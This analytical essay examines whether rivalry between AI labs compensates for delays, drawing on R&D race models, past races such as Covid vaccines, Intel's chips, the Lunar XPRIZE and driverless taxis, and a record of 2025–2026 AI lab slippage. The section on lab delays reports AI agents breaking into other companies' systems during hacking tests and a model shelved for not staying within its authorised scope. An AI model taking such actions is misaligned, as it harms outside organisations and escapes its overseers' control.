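In an invented example, two labs compete for a prize of $100 million, which they split if both succeed. The usual approach has a 40% chance of working, and if it works for one lab, it works for both. An unrelated approach has a 20% chance. If both labs take the usual approach, each can expect $20 million on average, and the chance of at least one success is 40%. If one lab switches, that chance rises to 52%. But the lab that switches can expect only $16 million, while its rival can expect $36 million, so neither wants to be the one to switch. If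 the unrelated approach had a 30% chance, switching would be worth $24 million, and the labs would take different approaches without any encouragement.

The labs in this example don't value similar results for their own sake. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefer correlation as such. The problem arises when the common approach is cheaper or more promising. Crowding can also lead firms to choose different approaches. In the model in *The road not taken*, all approaches are equally likely to succeed and firms prefer the cheap ones, but those attract more competitors, who would share the market for the new technology.

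Dasgupta and Maskin also studied how risky a project firms choose when their results are independent. They found that competing firms take more risk than is best for society, provided that very good results don't become rare too quickly. If a good result means finishing early, riskier projects bring the first finish forward by spreading out the finishing times, while similar projects delay it by making those times more correlated. Dasgupta and Maskin analysed the choices of risk and similarity separately, so their model does not show which effect is larger.

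They mention that rivals' results may be negatively correlated when only one method can solve a problem and nobody knows which. If exactly one of five equally plausible methods works, and five labs try one each, one lab is certain to have the right method, although each has only a 20% chance. The formula for independent labs would give a 67% chance that at least one has it. If all five labs choose the same method, that chance is 20%.

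### One large project or several small ones

In the patent-race models, an extra firm brings its own resources. But if the supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers is nearly fixed for a few years, a new lab has to take some from the other labs, so each lab works more slowly. A combined project would have all of the chips and researchers.

If N labs split a fixed stock of resources X equally, their combined success rate is N·h(X/N). Whether the split makes the first success come sooner depends on the returns to resources. If a lab's success rate grows with the square root of its resources, four labs with a quarter of the stock each would take half as long on average as a single project with all of it. If the rate grows with resources to the power of 1.5, they would take twice as long. Dasgupta and Maskin also accept that a single project is best if increasing returns outweigh the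 benefits of variety.

The result for diminishing returns also depends on how much luck affects finishing times. Suppose one project with the whole stock typically takes 36 months, and speed grows with the square root of resources. Each of five labs with a fifth of the stock would typically take about 80 months. With the previous section's spread of finishing times (s = 0.4), the first of five independent labs would take about 51 months, so the single project would be 15 months faster. Under the exponential distribution of the patent-race models, which has a much wider spread (s of about 1.3), five labs would cut the average wait from 36 months to 16. In the normal model, five labs would match the single project if s were about 0.7.

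One argument against pooling is that a single project would have less reason to hurry. Gilbert (2006) explains Kenneth Arrow's 1962 version of this argument in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the economics of competition and innovation. A monopolist that already profits from an old technology gains only the extra profit from a better one, whereas a firm in a competitive market has little existing profit to lose. But a monopolist that fears a new entrant may invest more than the entrant would, to keep its position. The argument is therefore strongest for a combined project that faces no outside rival.

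Another worry is that pooling would reduce variety. In principle, a single project could do everything that five labs can do and more, since it could run five teams, compare their early results as Nelson suggested, and then give the best team all the chips. Its managers might instead back one method and stop funding the rest. This is a real risk, but on Dasgupta and Maskin's account competing labs don't provide the ideal variety either.

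The number of labs may also be a poor measure of the number of attempts. According to *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, if each firm can run several projects aimed at the same innovation, the total number of projects does not depend on the number of firms. The result assumes intense price competition between firms that sell the new product. If the result holds for AI, merging two labs would not reduce the total number of attempts.

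Competition can also attract more resources. In the example based on Loury's model, five firms together spend 60% more than two firms do, even though each spends less. If the extra money buys more chips and trains more researchers, the labs have a larger stock to divide. If supply can't grow in time, they mostly bid up prices.

### A model of AI labs with a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, working paper, November 2026) applies this kind of analysis to AI. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving before its rivals improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab would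 wipe out every lab's gains.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint gains, the threshold would be r. Racing raises the threshold because each lab counts only its own share of the danger and hopes to take the prize from N − 1 others. With three labs, the threshold is 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule.

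| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a third lab shortens the race by almost 10 months, and adding a fourth shortens it by another 3.4. A fifth saves no time, because safety research takes a fixed 5% and the labs already spend everything else on capability research. These figures leave out luck, so all the labs in a given race finish on the same date, and adding labs saves time only because each lab tries harder. If finishing times also varied at random, adding labs would save more time, because the fastest lab would tend to finish sooner.

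Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to match. The model can therefore show how the duration changes with the number of labs, but it does not estimate the duration itself. The results are sensitive to κ. If κ is half as large, three labs take 29.4 months.

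Each lab in the model keeps its own computing power when another joins, so the model does not test the case for pooling that power. Gan contrasts this with a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in which the industry's total resources are fixed and dividing them among more labs shifts a larger share towards speed.

The effect of extra labs also depends on whether each one adds to the total danger. The table assumes that, at a given pace, the total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount, the threshold in Gan's formula is highest with three labs, and with five it falls back to the level it had with two. More labs could then mean slower research at each one.

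In Gan's model, if all labs published every finding immediately, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead by working faster. Immediate copying brought the first success forward in the previous section's example, but there the labs' effort was fixed.

### Memory and independence

Gilbert warns that results from the exponential model, in which past work gives a firm no advantage, don't hold for other plausible kinds of research. In some models he surveys, a firm succeeds once its accumulated research passes a threshold. A firm that falls far enough behind there gives up, and the leader continues as if it were alone. New entrants that start too far behind don't affect the leader's pace. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski (2003), where experience raises the chance of success but does not guarantee it, a leader may reduce its effort while a follower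 works harder to catch up.

Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's model also assume independence. Dasgupta and Maskin called this assumption unsatisfactory and also rejected the opposite assumption, perfect correlation.

The assumption matters most when a method might not work at all. If five independent labs would each need 60 months on average, the chance that at least one succeeds within 24 months is 86%. With ten labs, it is 98%. If each lab uses its own method, and each method has a 30% chance of being unable to reach the milestone, the chances fall to 73% and 93%. If all the labs share one such method, the chances are 61% and 69%, and no number of labs could raise them above 70%.

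## Past races with many teams

Earlier races offer some evidence of how strongly rival teams' delays are correlated. Covid-19 vaccines, leading-edge chips, a prize for a private Moon landing and driverless taxis each attracted several teams with roughly the same goal. The first vaccine arrived on time, but half of the candidates that the US government backed still had no American authorisation almost eight months later. Nobody won the Moon prize. Whether chips and driverless taxis arrived on time depends on whose plan and which milestone one uses.

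### Covid-19 vaccines

In May 2020, the US government launched a programme to speed up vaccine development. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the programme's goal as 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion.

The programme backed six candidates that used three technologies. mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a piece of the virus. Viral-vector vaccines deliver these instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the piece itself.

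| Developer | Technology | Position at the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | In public use since December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | In public use since December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | Large trial under way |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Large trial under way |
| Novavax | Protein | Large trial under way, large-scale manufacturing process not yet validated |
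| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | Large trial not yet started |

Vaccination began on 14 December 2020, slightly ahead of the target. The two authorisations came less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. According to GAO, this was considerably faster than for any previous vaccine.

Many of the other teams' setbacks delayed only the teams that had them. A timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* shows that AstraZeneca halted its large trial on 8 September 2020 and Johnson & Johnson halted its own on 12 October. Pfizer still announced its first results on 9 November. Sanofi and GSK postponed their vaccine to late 2021 because elderly people's immune response to it was too weak, according to the encyclopaedia article *Operation Warp Speed*. Outside the American portfolio, Merck abandoned its two candidates in January 2021, and CureVac's mRNA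 vaccine showed only 48% efficacy in its large trial that summer. None of these setbacks held up Pfizer or Moderna. By August 2021, GAO counted three authorised vaccines among the programme's candidates.

The race had far more than six teams if every vaccine candidate is counted. *COVID-19 Anti-Vaccine Sentiments* reports that the World Health Organization listed 48 candidates in clinical trials and 164 at earlier stages on 12 November 2020. But most had little chance of finishing early. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) sorted 235 candidates by funding and found that only 15 had at least $50 million in outside grants or 10 million advance orders. Another 178 came from small biotech firms or academic institutions without such support. Almost all the vaccine experts interviewed for the paper thought those teams were unlikely to succeed unless a larger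 company stepped in.

The two winners finished in the same month, so losing either one would hardly have delayed the first vaccine. Much of their speed came from changes that a single team could have made. One company told GAO that it reviewed its mid-stage trial data in three weeks before moving on, instead of the usual six months or so. Companies ran trial phases at the same time and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. In some cases the government carried the financial risk, much like the sponsor in Nelson's account of parallel projects.

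### Vaccines that could fail together

During 2020, economists advising governments on vaccine purchases had to estimate how far one candidate's failure would make others more likely to fail. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, treated success as a series of four hurdles:

chance that a candidate succeeds = q_o × q_p × q_s × q_j

Here q_o is the chance that a Covid-19 vaccine is feasible, q_p the chance that a candidate's general technology (its platform) works, q_s the chance that its particular version of the technology works, and q_j the chance that nothing goes wrong with the individual candidate. If a candidate fails for one of the first three reasons, every other candidate that depends on the same thing fails too, so only q_j reflects risk specific to one candidate.

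Estimates by Ahuja and colleagues in August 2020 imply that a viral-vector vaccine candidate in a large trial had a 29% chance of success and an RNA candidate 22%. Success meant passing the trials and reaching substantial production quickly. Each chance is the product of four probabilities. Three were the same for both candidates, with q_o at 0.9, q_s at 0.8 and q_j at 0.5 for a candidate in a large trial. The fourth, q_p, was 0.8 for viral-vector and protein vaccines and 0.6 for RNA vaccines, which no regulator had ever approved for human use.

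The table applies these inputs to invented portfolios to show how much the shared hurdles matter. In each portfolio, every candidate is in a large trial, and candidates with the same technology also use the same version of it.

| Portfolio | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Two RNA, two viral-vector and two protein candidates, if all risks were independent | 84% |
| The same six, with shared hurdles | 74% |
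| Six viral-vector candidates, with shared hurdles | 57% |
| Twelve viral-vector candidates, with shared hurdles | 58% |

Doubling the number of viral-vector teams from six to twelve adds one percentage point to the chance of success, while spreading six teams over three technologies adds 17. Under these assumptions, the correlation in success is 0.36 between two RNA candidates but only 0.04 between an RNA and a protein candidate. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the ρ used earlier, which was between finishing times. No portfolio can have more than a 90% chance of success, because a vaccine might not be feasible at all.

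The winning technology had a lower rating in the model than its more established rivals. Most of the experts McDonnell and colleagues interviewed also favoured technologies that had already produced vaccines. A sponsor who had backed six teams using the favourite technology would have backed neither of the first two authorised vaccines. The variety of technologies therefore helped in a way that a count of teams doesn't measure.

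McDonnell and colleagues asked the experts how much they could learn from one vaccine's success or failure about others of the same type. All five who answered for the common kind of viral-vector vaccine said a lot, while four of the seven who answered for mRNA said little. Later results fit the majority view on mRNA, since CureVac's vaccine disappointed while Pfizer's and Moderna's did very well. But few experts answered the question, and many found it difficult.

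All six American candidates trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If the spike had been a poor target, all six could have failed, whatever technology they used. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, warned in 2020 that the global portfolio might place too much emphasis on the spike. It turned out to be a good target, and the first two vaccines had an efficacy of about 95%, but their success doesn't show that the shared risk was small.

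### What forecasters expected in 2020

*A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020) gave the then-common estimate that a fast-tracked vaccine could be ready in about 12 to 18 months. The first vaccine arrived at the early end of that range. Most of the more detailed forecasts predicted a later date than the actual one.

Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed 28 vaccine experts in June and July 2020 for *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (2022). According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, the experts' typical best guess for the first results from a trial with at least 5,000 participants was March 2021, and their typical earliest date was December 2020. Pfizer announced its results in November 2020. The experts expected a vaccine to be available to the general public in September or October 2021, and in June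 at the earliest. American states had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April 2021. Because both events came before the experts' earliest dates, multiplying their forecasts by a standard slippage factor would have made them less accurate.

In October 2020, McDonnell and colleagues simulated the whole global portfolio of vaccine candidates, so their forecast allowed for the large number of teams. They estimated a 50% chance that a major regulator would approve a vaccine by the end of April 2021, and less than a 2% chance that one would do so in 2020. The forecast excluded emergency authorisations, such as the American ones of December 2020. But it included conditional approvals, so the European Union's conditional marketing authorisation of Pfizer's vaccine on 21 December 2020 counts.

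The forecast was too late partly because of the time estimates used for each stage. The most likely figures were nine months for a large trial and three more for regulatory approval, and the optimistic case was four months for both together. Moderna began its large trial on 27 July and had its emergency authorisation less than five months later. Shared causes can speed up a whole field as well as delay it, and the fact that both leading vaccines came close to the optimistic case at the same time suggests that one did so here. It may have been the pandemic itself, since a trial needs enough infections to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. McDonnell and colleagues noted that a widespread virus makes large trials quicker.

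### Why the doses came later

The programme met its target for the first doses long before it reached 300 million. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of that total and 32% of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by the end of March. The goal set a date only for the first doses, so how late the programme was depends on how people interpreted the goal.

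Extra teams helped less here because they needed many of the same things. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had normally arrived within a week before the pandemic. Trained staff and plants that could fill and seal vials were also scarce. GAO also reports that officials and companies listed the critical supplies that all six candidates had in common. A seventh team would have had to wait for those supplies too.

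Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) describe another shared cause of delay in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*. Faster vaccination would have been worth trillions of dollars to society, but drug companies were unlikely to have enough private incentive to build capacity at the scale and speed that this value justified. Every company faced the same weak incentive, so competition alone could not be expected to correct it.

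Some production problems were specific to one company. Ahuja and colleagues report that Johnson & Johnson had manufacturing setbacks, and that differences between AstraZeneca's factories led to errors in its trials that delayed approval. A successful rival can't fully replace lost output the way it can replace a failed discovery, because one working vaccine is enough to show that vaccination is possible, but the supply of doses is the total that all the successful companies make. Competition therefore makes up for delays much better when a milestone needs one success than when it needs many.

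### Intel's late process and its rivals

Chipmakers fit more transistors on a chip by developing new manufacturing processes, which they name after lengths in nanometres (nm). In 2018, *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*, in Tom's Hardware, cautioned that these names had become more marketing than measurement. The supercomputing website TOP500 treated the 7 nm processes of Intel's rivals as roughly equal in transistor density to Intel's 10 nm process. Four companies were working at about this level: Intel and GlobalFoundries in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea.

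Intel planned to release its first 10 nm chips in late 2016. Computing's *'Yield issues' delays Intel's shift to 10nm* describes how the date slipped to 2017, then late 2018, then 2019. Shilov (2018), in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*, attributes the last delay to low yield, meaning too few of the chips on each silicon wafer worked. Intel was printing its finest patterns in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning, and each extra pass made defects more likely.

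TSMC was starting high-volume production of 7 nm chips when Intel announced that delay in April 2018. Customers who needed chips of this density could get them from TSMC at least eight months before Intel expected to produce its own in volume, so competition offset part of Intel's delay. But TSMC was still more than a year behind Intel's original date, so it fell short in the hardest comparison from the first section, where the first finisher has to match the most ambitious plan. We also can't tell from TSMC's lead over Intel whether TSMC kept to its own schedule.

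The result changes if the milestone is the first chip shipped. Intel said in April 2018 that it was already shipping 10 nm chips in low volume, which would put it roughly level with TSMC. But Intel had an obvious reason to emphasise this easier milestone, because it had missed its main target. Tom's Hardware asked who the customers were, and Intel didn't name any. Engadget (2018) also said nobody knew what Intel was doing with the chips.

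Rivals' announcements also need to be treated with care, because counting them can overstate how many companies will succeed. In 2018, Electronic Design listed GlobalFoundries alongside TSMC as having announced volume production at 7 nm. Later that year, TOP500 reported that GlobalFoundries had halted work on the process.

### A machine with one supplier

One cause of Intel's difficulties also affected its rivals. Multi-patterning was necessary because a better printing method, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, wasn't ready for mass production. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength, so it can print fine patterns in fewer steps. Chipmakers had hoped to use it in the 2000s, but making a light source bright enough for a factory took many years longer.

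Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. When the machines were late, every chipmaker had to wait, and a new competitor would have had to wait too. Intel, Samsung and TSMC responded in 2012 by investing in ASML to help pay for its research. Helping ASML might shorten the delay, but racing each other could shorten only the work that remained once the machines arrived.

When EUV was finally ready, the rivals TSMC and Samsung adopted it at almost the same time. TOP500 reported both companies' announcements about using it in their 7 nm processes within the same month of 2018. We would expect such close timing if both had been waiting for the same thing, but each also had a reason to respond quickly to the other's news.

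TSMC had nevertheless begun mass production at 7 nm without EUV by using multi-patterning, which Intel took longer to make work. The lack of EUV machines therefore affected some companies more than others. A shared shortage delays every team by the full amount only if none of them finds a substitute, and having several companies made it more likely that at least one would. This is relevant to AI labs, which also depend on a handful of suppliers for their chips.

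### The Google Lunar XPRIZE

In September 2007, the XPRIZE Foundation and Google offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a spacecraft on the Moon, move at least 500 metres across the surface and send video back to Earth. The second team would get $5 million, and smaller prizes brought the total to $30 million. A team originally had to succeed by the end of 2012 to win the full first prize.

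The organisers extended the deadline at least three times, according to Air & Space's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One*. They later set a final date of 31 March 2018. Foust writes in *Eyes no longer on the prize* that they had also required teams to launch by the end of 2017 but dropped that condition. A director at the foundation told SpaceNews that the organisers had agreed in 2017 to allow no more extensions.

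Spaceflight Now's *Organizers confirm no teams will win Google Lunar X Prize* (2018) reported that only five of the 29 registered teams were still in the running at the end: Moon Express from the United States, TeamIndus from India, Hakuto from Japan, SpaceIL from Israel and the multinational Synergy Moon. None attempted a launch by the deadline. The original plan allowed a little over five years and the final deadline came after ten and a half, so even the first team to finish would have had a slippage factor above 2.

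XPRIZE blamed "the difficulties of fundraising, technical and regulatory challenges". The teams largely shared at least the fundraising and regulatory difficulties. Every team had to persuade investors to pay for a mission that would cost far more than the prize. SpaceIL's cost about $100 million, five times the first prize. Private Moon missions were also new to regulators. A team that solved its engineering problems could still fail for lack of money or permission.

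Two of the five finalists also depended on the same rocket, because Hakuto had arranged for its rover to travel on TeamIndus's lander. If that rocket did not fly, both teams would fail, so the five finalists amounted to four attempts to reach the Moon.

The lack of a winner doesn't prove that the teams' delays were correlated, because low individual chances could explain it just as well. If each of the five finalists had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be only about 10%. The causes XPRIZE named are better evidence of correlation than the result is.

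The deadline also affects how well the teams appear to have done. SpaceIL reached the Moon in April 2019, about a year after the contest ended, but its lander crashed. One more extension would have allowed at least one finalist to attempt a launch, though there still would have been no winner. A team that misses a deadline may be close to success or decades away, and a result of "no winner" doesn't show which.

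### Driverless taxis

In the 2010s, many companies promised cars that could carry passengers without a driver. The promises below were all for commercial services, but they differed greatly in scale.

| Company | Date of promise | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | August 2016 | High-volume driverless cars for ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, the start-up it backed for this purpose, closed in 2022 |
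| Waymo (owned by Alphabet, Google's parent) | November 2017 | Driverless rides for members of the public within months | Service open to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Fleets of driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco from 2022, funding ended in 2024 |
| Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | Small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

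The first public driverless service arrived well after Waymo's target date and about a year after General Motors', but before Ford's. Most companies missed their own targets, but competition still produced some kind of driverless service within the range of dates they had named, though not by the earliest.

How late it was depends on the milestone, as Waymo's progress shows:

| Milestone | Date |
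|---|---|
| Cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel | November 2017 |
| Commercial taxi service with a person still at the wheel | December 2018 |
| Rides without a safety driver for a few hundred selected customers | Summer 2019 |
| Driverless rides open to the public in part of Phoenix | October 2020 |
| Driverless rides open to everyone in San Francisco | June 2024 |

*Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* (Korosec, 2017) called Waymo the first company to put fully autonomous cars on public roads without a driver. Someone whose milestone was a working driverless car could have declared the race over then, a year before Waymo opened its commercial service with a person behind the wheel in case the car malfunctioned (Safe Home Alabama, *Waymo Launches Nation's First Commercial Self-Driving Taxi in Arizona*).

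Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that the early riders of 2019 had signed agreements not to discuss their experiences, so outsiders could not easily judge whether Waymo had met the milestone. Even in 2020, before the public opening, only 5–10% of rides were fully driverless, according to Waymo (2020). Claims Journal's *Waymo Opens Driverless Robo-Taxi Service to the Public in Phoenix* (2020) notes that the area open to the public that October covered 50 square miles and that some vans still had attendants on board. The service opened to everyone in San Francisco almost four years later.

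*The AI Progress Paradox*, a Second Thoughts essay about forecasting AI, offers an explanation for delays across the self-driving car industry. Driving involves a huge variety of rare situations, and companies discover many of them only once their cars are good enough to spend long periods on real roads. The essay mentions people who disabled cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, and a car that stopped in wet concrete. Learning to handle these situations is partly sequential, because a team has to solve its current problems before it can find the next ones. Extra teams can't skip those steps, and each team can underestimate how many remain because it hasn't yet encountered the later problems.

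The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the delay was shared. Some delays clearly affected only one company. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, while Waymo kept operating. Several companies also dropped out, which could mean the problem was harder than all of them expected or that their own approaches were worse. Waymo's long lead over most rivals suggests that differences between teams mattered a good deal.

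### The four races compared

The table gives EUV its own row because its delay had a different cause from Intel's.

| Race | Teams | Plan used for comparison | First success | Other teams | Main shared causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 6 backed by the US | First doses by January 2021 | December 2020 | Half not authorised in the US by August 2021 | Materials, factories, staff |
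| Chips at Intel's 10 nm level | 4 | Intel's date, late 2016 | TSMC, 2018 | Intel expected 2019, GlobalFoundries stopped | Lack of EUV machines |
| EUV in mass production | 3 leading chipmakers | Hopes for the 2000s | About 2018–19 | All waited for the machines | A single supplier |
| Lunar XPRIZE | 29, later 5 finalists | End of 2012 | None by March 2018 | No launch attempt | Money, launches, regulation |
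| Driverless taxis | 4 in the table above | 2018–2021 | October 2020, part of Phoenix | Years late or closed | Rare situations on the road |

Competition helped most when only one team had the problem and a rival was already close behind or ahead. Sanofi's vaccine problems did not hold up Pfizer and Moderna, and Intel's yield problems did not hold up TSMC. Competition helped least when the teams were waiting for the same machine, material or source of money. This pattern agrees with the mathematics, including the limit set by work that extra teams cannot shorten, but the cases are not enough to estimate ρ. That would require each team's planned and actual dates for a common milestone, and many teams never finished.

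Four races are also too few to estimate how often competition keeps the first success on time. If vaccines and taxis count as successes and chips and the Moon prize as failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 7% to 93%. Using Waymo's own date for taxis, or TSMC's for chips, could change the count.

Hindsight also affects the choice of races. The vaccine race is an obvious example because it succeeded so well, and Intel's delay is well known because Intel had long led the industry. The Moon prize left a clear record of failure only because it had a sponsor, a public deadline and a closing announcement. Most races without a winner have none of these. Their teams lose funding at different times and move on to other work.

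The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much the choice of races can distort a comparison. In 1984, the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years, but decades of work by many teams have not produced an approved one. The experts McDonnell and colleagues interviewed considered a Covid-19 vaccine much easier to develop. If the table had included HIV instead of Covid-19, competition would look far less effective. A fairer test would start from a list of races drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as every technology prize with a fixed deadline, and count those that ended without a winner.

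## AI labs' missed dates and the gaps between labs

Leading AI labs missed many of their own dates in 2025 and 2026, and rivals nearly always improved on the best existing model in the meantime. This fits the argument that competition makes up for delays, but missed dates don't measure how much time competition saves. The gaps between labs are a better guide, and they suggest that the first lab to reach a milestone gets there roughly two to five months before the average lab. That lead could offset most or all of the delay on a short project, but less than half of it on a two-year project that runs a year late.

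### Delays at five labs

The table lists well-documented delays at five American labs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model gets rewards for good answers or successful actions.

| Lab and project | Plan | Outcome | Stated or reported cause | Private or shared | Who advanced the frontier meanwhile |
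|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025, then June | Autumn or later, then no release | Too little improvement over earlier models | Probably private | OpenAI, Google |
| xAI, Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Unreleased on 10 November 2026 | None given | Unclear | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Anthropic, general release of Mythos | February 2026 | June 2026 | Protection against misuse in cyberattacks | Private, deliberate | Anthropic itself, with the model it held back |
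| Meta, Avocado | Mid-March 2026 | At least May, according to reports | Weaker than rivals' models in internal tests | Private | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 | Apparently shelved | Weak coding performance | Private | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | No break planned | Two-week pause in August 2026, largest run on hold until 28 August | An attack by its own agents on another company | Partly shared, deliberate | Anthropic, then OpenAI in September |
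| xAI, Grok 4.7 | About 12 September 2026 | Some ten days late | None given | Unclear | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Shelved | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Private, deliberate | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next generation | Start in November 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | Better security and alignment | Private, deliberate | Too early to tell |

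Some of these plans were never public. Meta never publicly committed to a date for Behemoth, as Nusca (2025) noted in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes April and June as internal targets. Meta had picked April to coincide with its first AI conference for developers. Outsiders learnt of the targets only because Meta missed them. A lab that meets an internal target usually makes no news, so the table can't show the share of plans that labs meet, which is p in the at-least-one formula.

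Outsiders also rarely know when a project began, so they can calculate few slippage factors, but they can make a rough estimate in two cases. Meta began the last stage of work on Avocado in January 2026 and set a target of mid-March, according to The Indian Express's *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns*. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). If Muse Spark is Avocado's public name, that stage took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as planned.

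The other case is Grok 4.7. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, said the model would launch in ten days, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. The launch took about twice that long.

Musk had also said that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models. It came out about ten days late and without the capability he had promised. On its release, he ranked his company third in coding by AI agents, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026). In June he had promised a completely new model every month for the rest of the year, and that schedule slipped too.

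Most of the causes in the table affected a single lab each. Google's chief executive had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026. Late that month, Google added programming examples to the training data, found that they helped less than expected and reportedly restarted training, according to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026). In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might have shelved the model and noted that Google ranked eighth among labs on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models.

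xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, offers an even clearer example. Musk blamed its delay on his engineers' decision to replace two widely used software tools and rewrite the code in C and C++, according to Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026). Nobody else had to wait for that.

Some delays happened because a rival had released a better model. In Meta's internal tests, its Avocado model beat Google's Gemini 2.5, released in March 2025, but not Gemini 3.0, released that November. Without Gemini 3.0, Meta might have released Avocado on schedule. Labs compare a new model with the best one on the market, so the standard for release rises whenever a competitor succeeds. Missed release dates therefore overstate how late labs are in reaching a fixed level of capability, the kind of milestone that matters for forecasts of advanced AI.

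The pauses at OpenAI are harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had found that its models breached three organisations during tests. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

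The companies decided separately, but both were reacting to the same kind of danger at about the same time. This is the clearest sign of a shared cause among the delays in the table. These two delays held back the frontier only briefly, since OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI paused training again later that month. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If incidents become more common as agents become more capable, several labs may more often have to stop at the same time.

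### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

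Anthropic delayed pretraining its next Claude model and may begin in January. Several headlines made this sound like a late product, including *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), although both articles explain that the change concerns pretraining. Anthropic has named no release date for the model, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so it has not missed one.

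The same essay also disclosed a real pause on releases, so the two measures were easy to confuse, though Scripps News reports them separately. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved. The pause delayed some launches, but Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic had also made the decision before the essay appeared. On 26 October, it told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes this and adds that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The author still believes that Anthropic changed its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

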